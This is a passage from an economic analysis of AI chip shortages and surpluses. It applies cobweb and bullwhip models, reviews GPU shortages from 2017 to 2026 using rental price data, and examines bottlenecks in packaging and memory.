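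Money can also flow from suppliers to buyers. An analyst on the July call noted that some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that buy AI computing. This lets the buyers order more than they could otherwise afford, which makes demand look stronger for as long as the investment continues. Wei said TSMC didn't make such arrangements.

### Building in response to today's price

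High prices encourage suppliers to build, and if they all respond to the same high price, they build too much. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) gives the classic account of how this can create a cycle. Producers decide how much to produce based on today's price, but their output arrives later. A high price leads to a large output, which lowers the price. The low price then leads to a small output, which raises the price again. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of price and output looks like a cobweb.

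The size of the swings depends on how strongly suppliers and customers respond to the price. If rents are *p* times their normal level, suppose suppliers build p^s times the normal capacity, where *s* is the price elasticity of supply. When that capacity opens, rents become

p^(−s/e)

times the normal level. Suppose rents start 56% above normal and the elasticity of demand is 1. If *s* is 0.5, rents go to 20% below normal, then 12% above, then 5% below, and the cycle dies out. If *s* is 1, rents alternate between 56% above normal and 36% below it forever. If *s* is larger still, each swing is bigger than the last. Ezekiel distinguished these three cases, and also extended the analysis to goods that take two or three periods to produce.

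In this model, one disturbance can cause a series of shortages without any further shocks. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* quotes Ezekiel's conclusion that excess capacity could occur even under perfect competition.

The usual objection to the cobweb model is that it assumes producers never learn. If chipmakers know that high prices make everyone build, they should expect lower prices by the time their factories open, and build less. The encyclopedia article *Cobweb Cycles* explains that when producers have rational expectations, an idea the economist John Muth developed in 1961, the cycle disappears apart from the effects of random shocks. The result is much like the forecast-error model.

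Chip suppliers probably fall somewhere between the two. TSMC sends its own staff to check whether American data centres have buildings and power, which it wouldn't need to do if it only followed prices. But it also reacts to current signals. Morningstar describes TSMC's July budget increase as a response to cloud companies raising their 2027 budgets.

The cobweb is more of a danger in memory chips. Wei said TSMC doesn't suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that. He also said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. By the newsvendor rule, a memory maker that expected such a margin to last would build enough capacity to meet the 86th percentile of demand, and would have spare capacity about six times in seven. It also has more reason to build than TSMC does, because a customer it turns away can go to either of two large rivals. But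 the margin is that high only because memory is in short supply, and it will fall if all three companies build.

### Orders that exaggerate demand

Suppliers also watch their orders, which can swing much more than final demand. Lee and colleagues call this the bullwhip effect, because a small movement at one end of the supply chain becomes a large one at the other. Procter & Gamble noticed that babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders rose and fell, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more.

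One cause is ordinary forecasting. A shop that sells 20 more packs than usual may order an extra 20 to refill the shelf and another 30 because it expects sales to stay high. The wholesaler sees an increase of 50, makes its own forecast and orders even more.

Lee and colleagues showed that this can happen when everyone behaves rationally. In their model, sales in each period follow

D(t) = d + ρ × D(t − 1) + u(t)

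where *d* is a constant, *u* is random and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of one period's sales carries over to the next. If goods take *v* periods to arrive, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales works out at

1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) / (1 − ρ)

This is always above 1 and grows with *v*. If ρ is 0.8 and goods arrive immediately, orders have 1.6 times the variance of sales. If a period is a quarter and goods take two years to arrive, orders have 7.2 times the variance, so a typical swing in orders is about 2.7 times as large as one in sales. The model assumes that the shop can return unsold goods for free and that sales have no long-term growth, so these numbers don't apply directly to AI chips. But longer delays should still make chip orders swing more, because a longer wait makes a buyer stock up for more of the future.

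Rationing causes another distortion, which Lee and colleagues describe in a companion article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997). When goods are short, a manufacturer may give each customer the same fraction of its order, so customers order more than they need. Suppose customers need 100,000 GPUs and the seller has 80,000. Expecting to get 80% of their orders, they ask for 125,000. The seller can now fill only 64%, so next time they ask for about 156,000, which is 56% more than they need. If the seller then builds enough capacity for every order, 36% of it will be idle when customers buy only the 100,000 they need.

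Something similar happened when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, but managers couldn't tell which were real. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders, and HP lost millions of dollars on unsold stock and unnecessary capacity.

The AI chip market meets the conditions for this. TSMC allocates wafers among its customers, and Wei said he believes every customer tells him the truth, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three cloud companies each sincerely plan to win half the market and order accordingly, their combined orders will be 50% too high. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware for *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* that chip companies have "precisely zero" real visibility into demand, partly because customers order twice when supplies are tight.

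Nobody outside these companies knows how much double ordering there is. In April 2026 kakashiii111 claimed that cloud companies had hundreds of thousands of GPUs waiting for data centres, but cited no source for the number. 张 reports that TSMC's checks on data centres had found good progress by October, though TSMC has an interest in saying so. Rising rents don't rule out a stockpile, because they reflect a shortage of working GPUs and would rise even if warehouses were full of uninstalled ones.

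Customers' double ordering and suppliers' caution partly cancel out. A supplier that scales down its customers' forecasts by the right amount will build about enough. If it scales them down too much, it prolongs the shortage and encourages customers to exaggerate more.

### Memory chips and optical fibre

Memory makers have been through these cycles many times. In the 1980s, computer companies repeatedly feared a shortage of DRAM, a computer's working memory. Lee and colleagues write that customers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver, and cancelled the rest. Orders rose sharply without any rise in consumption.

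A later cycle shows how a surplus can lead to the next shortage. During the pandemic, PC and phone makers stockpiled memory, then bought less while they used up their stocks. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it went from a profit of $8.7 billion to a loss of $5.8 billion. Micron and its rivals cut production and investment, and were short of capacity again when AI demand surged. Around the end of 2025, Micron suggested it could supply only half to two-thirds of the demand it expected, according to Tom's Hardware.

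The memory industry is probably the best precedent for repeated shortages, because its factories take a long time to build and a few companies supply most of the market. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says chipmakers expand carefully because they remember past booms and busts. If he is right, each surplus makes suppliers more cautious and the next shortage more likely.

The fibre-optic surplus of 2001 shows how overestimating growth in demand can lead an industry to build too much. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid huge amounts of cable, and executives often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost 13-fold a year. It had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, estimated that from 1997 it was only about doubling each year. In the forecast-error model, a company that built one year ahead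 for 13-fold growth and got a doubling would have used 15% of its capacity. By 2001 only a few percent of the installed fibre was carrying traffic, and several of the companies that laid it later went bankrupt.

Companies left some of that fibre idle on purpose. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so a company that has dug one can add extra strands cheaply. Co, the newsvendor model's cost of overstocking, was therefore low, and it made sense to lay far more fibre than anyone yet needed. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground, much as better software lets existing chips serve more customers.

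Extra accelerators are expensive, so companies have less reason to buy them long before they need them. A surplus of accelerators could also end sooner than a surplus of fibre. If demand kept doubling every year and no new capacity opened, the idle 36% in the two-year example would be in use in less than eight months. Fibre that was 95% unused would take more than four years to fill at the same rate. But if the surplus arose because demand had stopped growing, the accelerators might stay idle until they were obsolete.

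## GPU shortages and surpluses since 2017

GPUs have run short four times since 2017, and each of the first three shortages gave way to falling prices within about two years. Cryptocurrency mining caused the first shortage and much of the second. Advances in AI software set off the third, in 2023, and the fourth, in 2026. Only the last two fit the argument that AI progress causes shortages by outpacing chip production, and GPU rental prices were falling again by late November 2026.

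### Cryptocurrency mining, 2017–18

Cryptocurrency mining, not AI, caused the first shortage. People could earn Ethereum by "mining", which meant doing repetitive calculations that suited ordinary gaming GPUs. Miners would pay more for a card when the coin's price rose, and it went from about $8 at the start of 2017 to about $1,400 in January 2018. By then, Nvidia's GTX 1070, which had a list price of about $380, was selling for $700 or more. Shops limited how many cards each customer could buy. Astronomers at Berkeley who search for alien signals told the BBC that they couldn't get the GPUs they needed.

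Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in January 2018 that foundries were delivering enough silicon and that memory supply was limiting production. Chipmakers also had reason to be wary of expanding capacity for cryptocurrency miners, whose demand could disappear as quickly as it had appeared.

Ethereum lost more than 90% of its value during 2018, and cryptocurrency miners stopped buying new graphics cards and sold their old ones. By November, shops and distributors had too many of Nvidia's mid-range cards, and the company's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier. Miners and gamers bought through the same shops, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the demand would last. In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges that it had failed to tell investors how much mining had contributed to its sales.

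### The pandemic shortage, 2020–22

Nvidia's RTX 3080 went on sale in September 2020 for $699 and sold out within minutes. People stuck at home were buying computers and games consoles, and Ethereum's price had recovered enough to make mining profitable again. Makers of cars, phones and laptops were competing for many of the same factories and components. In May 2021 German shops charged about three times the list price for Nvidia's newest cards, according to the hardware site 3DCenter. The financial firm Susquehanna estimated that the wait for chips of all kinds reached about 27 weeks in spring 2022.

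GPU prices were back near list price by the summer of 2022. Ethereum had lost more than three quarters of its value since November, and demand for computers had weakened. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's gaming revenue was 33% lower than a year earlier, and the company took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mainly for stock it no longer expected to sell. In September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which permanently ended the demand for GPUs to mine it.

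OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later. The world's main seller of GPUs had been writing off stock only months before the largest rise in demand in its history, which is strong evidence for premise 4. The unsold gaming cards did little to help, because large models need accelerators with more memory and faster links between chips.

### How rents are measured

From 2023 on, rents are a better guide to shortages and surpluses than purchase prices, because most users of AI chips rent them. But "GPU rent" can refer to several different prices.

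On-demand listings give the hourly price of renting a GPU with no commitment. Providers seldom change these prices, so in a shortage the price may stay the same while the machines sell out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* therefore recommends watching how many machines are in use instead.

Contracts of six months or more make up most of the market, but companies negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers about these contracts every month, reports the middle half of the answers, and checks them against actual deals. It also arranges a few of the deals, so it has inside knowledge but stands to gain from a busy market. It considers the one-year rate the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, because both smaller customers and overflow demand from the largest buyers go to one-year contracts.

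A third kind of index records only completed deals. The data company Ornn publishes one that tracks settled hourly prices, as its paper *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* notes. Such an index can reflect price changes within days, but it mainly follows short-term rentals.

Measures of GPU rental prices can differ a lot at the same moment. In mid-October 2026, an index of deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Continuing the first series with the second would create a false 29% price increase.

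Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre builders earn per megawatt of capacity. The cloud company CoreWeave earned about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Some of the five-year contracts may have been signed when rents were lower. Still, a customer who signs for five years is paying for chips that will be old by the end, so a high rent today is a poor guide to the average rent over a chip's life.

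### The H100 shortage of 2023

Nvidia's H100 had just reached customers when ChatGPT made large technology companies want to train language models. By April 2023, sellers on eBay were asking more than $40,000 for an H100. In late 2023, buyers waited 8 to 11 months for delivery, according to analysts at the bank UBS. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' demand for advanced packaging, and that he expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half.

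SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that rents on one-year contracts hardly moved, ranging from $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of the year and from $2.65 to $3.30 in the second. Its price history begins in 2023, so it can't show whether rents had jumped before that. The shortage led to a queue more than to higher prices, so contract rents alone would not have revealed it.

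The episode fits the shortage argument well. New software changed what customers wanted within weeks, few suppliers had expected it, and packaging capacity took more than a year to catch up.

### Falling rents in 2024–25

By February 2024 UBS put the wait at three to four months. The table gives SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rate for the H100 alongside the company's composite index, a broader average that also includes prices from cloud companies and marketplaces.

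| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.83 |
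| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint of the contract range fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. TSMC had expanded its packaging, and many new cloud companies were renting out the same chip. According to SemiAnalysis, these companies had plenty of machines before late 2025 and competed on price to keep them in use.

An ageing chip should get cheaper as better ones arrive, so the fall in rent doesn't necessarily mean there was a glut. New AI chips gave buyers about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. If the H100's rent had fallen in proportion, it would have been about $1.22. By that rough standard, H100s kept their value better than expected.

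Customers still had to wait for the newest chips. In October 2024 Nvidia told analysts that it had sold the next twelve months' supply of Blackwell, and in November 2025 it said that cloud GPUs were "sold out". That month, one-year H100 contracts cost $1.45 to $2.00, almost the lowest in the series. One product can be scarce while compute in general is getting cheaper, so a seller's account of its orders is a poor measure of the whole market.

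So supply did ease for more than a year and a half between the shortages of 2023 and 2026, and they count as two.

### The shortage of 2026

The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. In late 2025 most people in the industry had expected rental prices for Hopper GPUs such as the H100 to keep falling as Blackwell machines arrived. Financial analysts were also criticising cloud companies at the time for assuming that a GPU would earn money for six years.

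By February, on-demand H100s had sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 Hopper GPUs, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had charged two or three years earlier, even though the H100 was now a previous-generation chip. Yet list prices barely changed, with SemiAnalysis's composite index staying between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March.

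Coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, were the most visible new source of demand, and users began to run several at once. SemiAnalysis also names image and video generators, open-weight models, and start-ups that had just raised money to spend on GPUs. It estimated that AI tools returned five to ten times their cost, so GPU rental prices could rise a long way before customers cut back. That estimate is based partly on its own staff's heavy use of Claude Code, and SemiAnalysis notes that many large companies had hardly noticed agents yet.

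Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came just before, or at the same time as, a jump in rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. But laboratories release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release. Demirer and colleagues also found that most releases brought no unusual rise in use on OpenRouter, which is another reason to doubt that releases caused the jumps. The broader growth in the use of agents is a more convincing cause than any single model.

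High memory prices made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of computer memory were about four and five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs rose. New clusters then looked less profitable, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned them. The Information's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* reports that the higher costs also led many cloud companies to charge their customers more.

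Memory constraints alone probably do not explain the rise in GPU rental prices. The owner of an H100 bought in 2023 paid nothing extra for memory in 2026, and could charge more only because customers had so few alternatives. Memory constraints reduced those alternatives by limiting the supply of new machines, but existing ones would not have sold out if demand had been weak.

Customers and cloud companies then made the shortage worse by preparing for it. Customers with on-demand machines refused to give them up. AI laboratories renewed their contracts for old Hopper clusters, so these never returned to the market. Cloud companies hurried to buy hardware before prices rose. As with HP's printers, it was hard to tell how much of this demand would last once supply improved.

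### From spring to the autumn peak

The short-term rent for a B200 on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz, who expected it to settle above $5 for the summer. It reached $6.38 by early September and peaked on November 8 at about $9.95, more than four times the March price.

Prices for older chips then rose too. In late April an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, cost about $3.15, which was $1.80 less than a B200. By November 11 its price had reached about $7.77. Ornn argues that open-weight models keep older GPUs useful, since the cheapest suitable open-weight model does a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

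These rises apply only to short-term rentals. The H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but less memory, cost $2.74 in October on the other index of deals. The difference in memory can't explain most of the gap between that price and the H200's $7.77. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two indices cover, so the rises don't show that the average AI company's rent had quadrupled since March.

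B200 rents rose 48% from late August to late November, while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). A company whose rent and token prices changed that much would have needed to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. OpenAI's efficiency gains suggest that a company could have achieved some of that increase in three months, but not nearly all of it.

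*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Use of AI surged in response, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. If growth in customers' spending keeps slowing, AI companies will eventually be unable to pay ever higher rents.

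### The fall in November

Ornn's index turned down in October and November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese financial news report, gives the late-November prices and how far each had fallen from its peak. The peak prices below are calculated from those two figures. The B300 is an improved Blackwell chip.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak price, per hour | Price around November 24 | Fall |
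|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | November 8 | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | November 11 | about $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |

On November 24 SemiAnalysis told clients it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". Its main example was SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres and rents much of their capacity to other AI companies. SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. This removed most of the premium that small customers had paid for scarce machines and brought their prices roughly into line with what Anthropic and Google paid for very large clusters.

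SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price for the same chip. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says that neither company had confirmed the price cut or the end of the lease, and that Anthropic's reasons were unclear. It also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which says the fixed terms of some of its contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

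The lease is small compared with the attention it received. At Ornn's price, 50,000 H200s would cost about $240 million a month. That is less than a tenth of the $3.1 billion a month that, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all the capacity it has contracted for is running. Anthropic may only be replacing old chips with better ones. Its executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX arrangement would not last beyond the middle of 2027, but Elon Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted much more.

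Other sellers also had servers left over. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who arrange GPU deals and suggests that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use.

Reselling is ambiguous evidence on its own. SemiAnalysis had already found customers subletting parts of their clusters in March, when GPUs were almost impossible to get. Customers may sublet because rents have risen so far that the GPUs are worth more to someone else, or because they have no use for them. Falling rents make the second explanation more likely for November.

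### The remote-access rule

A change in American export rules also made more chips available. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published on November 15, announced a rule to stop this.

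The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

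SemiAnalysis expected the rule to increase the supply of chips in the United States, because sellers would redirect chips meant for Chinese customers in South-East Asia. Other renters would then have more chips available, without any increase in production.

The rule probably added to a fall in rents that had already begun. All three of Ornn's peaks came before the announcement, the B300's by about a month. But Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected some of the changes, so a few sellers may have acted early.

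### Dip, split or surplus

A small change in demand could have caused a fall of this size. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November, or about 8% a month. If demand stopped growing for one month, rents would have to fall by about 8% with a price elasticity of 1, or by 15% with an elasticity of 0.5, for customers to rent all the machines. Those figures are close to the falls for the B200 and the H200. A pause of a few weeks in demand growth would therefore look the same, at first, as the start of a long surplus.

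Some evidence suggests that the decline was only a dip. Ornn's price for the B200 was $8.92 in early December, still 40% higher than three months earlier, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The report describes the decline as small and as a one-time result of the new rule, with no sign that demand was drying up. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) recorded rises for the H100, H200 and B200 in the week to November 28. Even SpaceX's price of $5 for an H200 in 2027 is far above the April price of about $3.15.

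Musk offered a different explanation, that the market was splitting in two. He said rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising, sometimes considerably, for large clusters built to train models, and that SpaceX's average rent was still going up. This is technically plausible, because training a large model requires thousands of chips with fast links in one place, and a developer can't assemble such a cluster from spare machines in different buildings. But Musk was defending his own company's prices, and his explanation doesn't easily account for the 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering below the market price even though they were ten times his threshold. The split may instead be between new training clusters and everything else.

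The main evidence for a surplus is that several signs appeared together: unsold servers, start-ups with too much capacity, a price cut by a major owner and slower growth in customers' spending. SpaceX had an extra reason to cut prices first, because most of its leases were short and it expected a large delivery of newer chips in 2027. Other owners may soon have to decide whether to do the same. In the models of delayed supply, a surplus would also begin at about this time, as machines ordered during the panic of early 2026 come into use.

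The market for small clusters met this report's definition of a surplus in late November, since prices fell and some machines had no buyer. The evidence is still too thin to show a surplus in the market as a whole, because it covers only about six weeks, mostly in short-term rentals, and few prices are public for the large contracts that account for most compute. The available prices do show that the shortage had stopped getting worse. Lower rates on new large contracts would be much better evidence of a general surplus than another price cut for small clusters.

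### How few cases there are

The four shortages in nine years are not four independent tests of the argument. The first two both depended on Ethereum, and AI software played no important part in either. They do show that a burst of demand, whatever its cause, can exhaust the supply of GPUs and then leave a surplus.

That leaves two cases, 2023 and 2026, with one easing between them, so shortages caused by AI software have recurred once. The two cases are also connected, because Nvidia and TSMC supplied most of the chips both times, and TSMC's investment cuts in 2023 and 2024 contributed to the second shortage.

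Major advances in software don't reliably cause shortages, and a list of shortages leaves out the advances that didn't. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the price of one-year H100 contracts fell from $2.15–2.45 per GPU-hour in the third quarter of 2024 to $1.80–2.10 in the first quarter of 2025. Reasoning models may have added to demand later, through the agents built on them.

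| Shortage | What raised demand | An advance in AI software? | What limited supply | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Ethereum mining | No | Memory, and chipmakers' caution about miners | About a year | Ethereum's price collapsed, leaving unsold cards |
| 2020–22 | Home computing and Ethereum mining | No | Factory capacity and components | Almost two years | Ethereum's price and computer sales fell, leaving unsold cards |
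| 2023 to early 2024 | The rush to build language models after ChatGPT | Yes | Advanced packaging | About a year | TSMC expanded packaging, and rents fell for more than a year and a half |
| 2026 | Coding agents, with help from AI video and open-weight models | Yes | Advanced chips, and costly memory that delayed new servers | At least ten months | Easing in November, with more machines on offer and a new export rule; not clearly over |

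## How the scarcest part of the supply chain has changed

A different part of the supply chain has limited output in each GPU shortage since 2017. It was memory in 2018, factory capacity in 2021, packaging in 2023, and both advanced chips and memory in 2026. This suggests a rival explanation for repeated shortages that doesn't depend on how fast AI software advances. An accelerator needs several inputs, so when suppliers make more of the scarcest one, another becomes the limit.

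### Output equals the smallest input

Suppose each input is counted by the number of accelerators it could support in a year. The number customers can use is then

usable accelerators = min(logic, packaging, HBM, power and buildings)

The table gives an invented example, in thousands of accelerators a year.

| Stage | Logic | Packaging | HBM | Power and buildings | Usable accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
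| Start | 200 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 100 |
| Packaging doubles | 200 | 200 | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| HBM doubles too | 200 | 200 | 240 | 150 | 150 |
| Power doubles too | 200 | 200 | 240 | 300 | 200 |

Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only 20%, because there is only enough HBM for 120,000 accelerators. If customers want 180,000, the shortage lasts until the last step, even though no new software has changed demand.

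Actual output can be lower still, because companies don't pool their parts. Suppose one company has packaging for 70,000 accelerators and HBM for 90,000, while another has packaging for 30,000 and HBM for 20,000. They could build 100,000 if they pooled their parts, but separately they can build only 90,000. The market researcher TrendForce describes a similar mismatch in findings published by I-Connect007. Nvidia moved early to reserve wafers, packaging, HBM and a special glass cloth for circuit boards, while delays in securing parts held back Google's growth.

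The amount of each part in an accelerator also changes between designs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the HBM for 3.6 million H100s is enough for only a million B300s. A new design can therefore make memory the scarcest part even if its supply doesn't fall. Reasoning models and agents are one reason designers put more memory beside each chip.

### Epoch AI's study of chip parts

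The best data on these limits come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which covers accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many of each chip the companies had made, mainly from sales, and multiplied by the parts each one needs. It then compared the total with the world's supply:

share of supply = (chips made × parts per chip ÷ yield) / global supply

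Yield is the fraction of chips that survive production. A million finished B300s hold 288 million gigabytes of HBM, but if the packaging yield is 95%, making them takes about 303 million gigabytes.

Factories use these parts weeks before the finished chip is sold, so Epoch AI dated the use of HBM and packaging to about eight weeks before the sale and the use of logic to about ten. Its *Methodology* gives the four designers' combined share by quarter.

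| Quarter | Packaging | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines quickly, and memory became the limit during 2025. Spending on parts rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

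The figures for packaging are better evidence of a shortage than those for HBM. Epoch AI compared packaging use with estimated capacity, so idle packaging lines would lower the share. It compared HBM use with sales rather than capacity, and if AI companies were the only buyers, their share would be close to 100% even in a glut. Part of the rise in the HBM share came from the loss of Chinese buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect, and Chinese purchases then collapsed.

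However, other evidence suggests that HBM was short. All three makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

### Why logic was easier to get

Epoch AI estimated that across 2025, the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The longer methodology gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

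These shares limit how far AI companies could expand by outbidding other buyers. A group of buyers with a share *s* of a fixed supply can increase its purchases by a factor of at most 1/s. With a 12% share, the group could buy about eight times as much, but with a 90% share it could buy only about 11% more, and further growth would have to wait for new capacity.

AI companies can also afford to pay more for logic, which made up only about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's parts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Doubling the price of logic would have raised the total cost of the parts by about 13%. But TSMC allocates its wafers rather than auctioning them, so a buyer that can pay more may still have to wait.

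Buyers of packaging and HBM have few alternative suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain by summing the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 equal-sized companies, and HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4.

### How AI made memory expensive for everyone

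Outbidding other buyers can indirectly increase the supply of HBM, because memory makers can switch production lines to it from the ordinary memory used in phones and PCs. But a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much of a wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to Micron. If a factory that makes only ordinary memory moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, it loses 10% of its ordinary memory output and gains only about a third of that amount in HBM, so its total output in gigabytes falls by almost 7%.

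Han (2026) reports in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by June 2026 the shortage had spread from HBM to nearly every kind of memory. HBM was part of the cause, but AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that North American cloud companies' orders for ordinary memory were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

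The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide revenue from DRAM, which includes HBM, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That implies the average price rose about 4.5-fold. At that rate, phone memory that cost the manufacturer $30 in 2025 would cost about $135 a year later.

These figures are also strong evidence for premise 2, that supply takes years to respond. Quantity rose 4% after a 4.5-fold rise in price, which implies a price elasticity of supply of about 0.03. The long-run elasticity must be higher, because memory makers have started to expand and any factory they began in response will take years to open.

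Phone and PC makers are struggling to absorb the cost, but prices are still expected to rise. *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash storage in the fourth quarter. Long-term contracts with price caps now cover almost half of DRAM purchases, which slows the average price increase but leaves less DRAM for other buyers. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expected the leading makers' total shipments to keep growing, so the cuts probably apply to buyers without long-term contracts.

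Expensive memory can also leave AI companies with less money for everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that the share going to memory and flash storage will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would have about $105 for processors, buildings, power and other non-memory spending in 2026 and $95 in 2027, a fall of about 9% in a year when their total budgets grow by half.

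Akimitsu argues that a higher price for an input early in the supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product, so the main danger is losing the input altogether. That is plausible for gallium, a metal the industry uses in small amounts, but not for memory, which made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's parts even before most of the 2026 price rise.

### Packaging at the end of 2026

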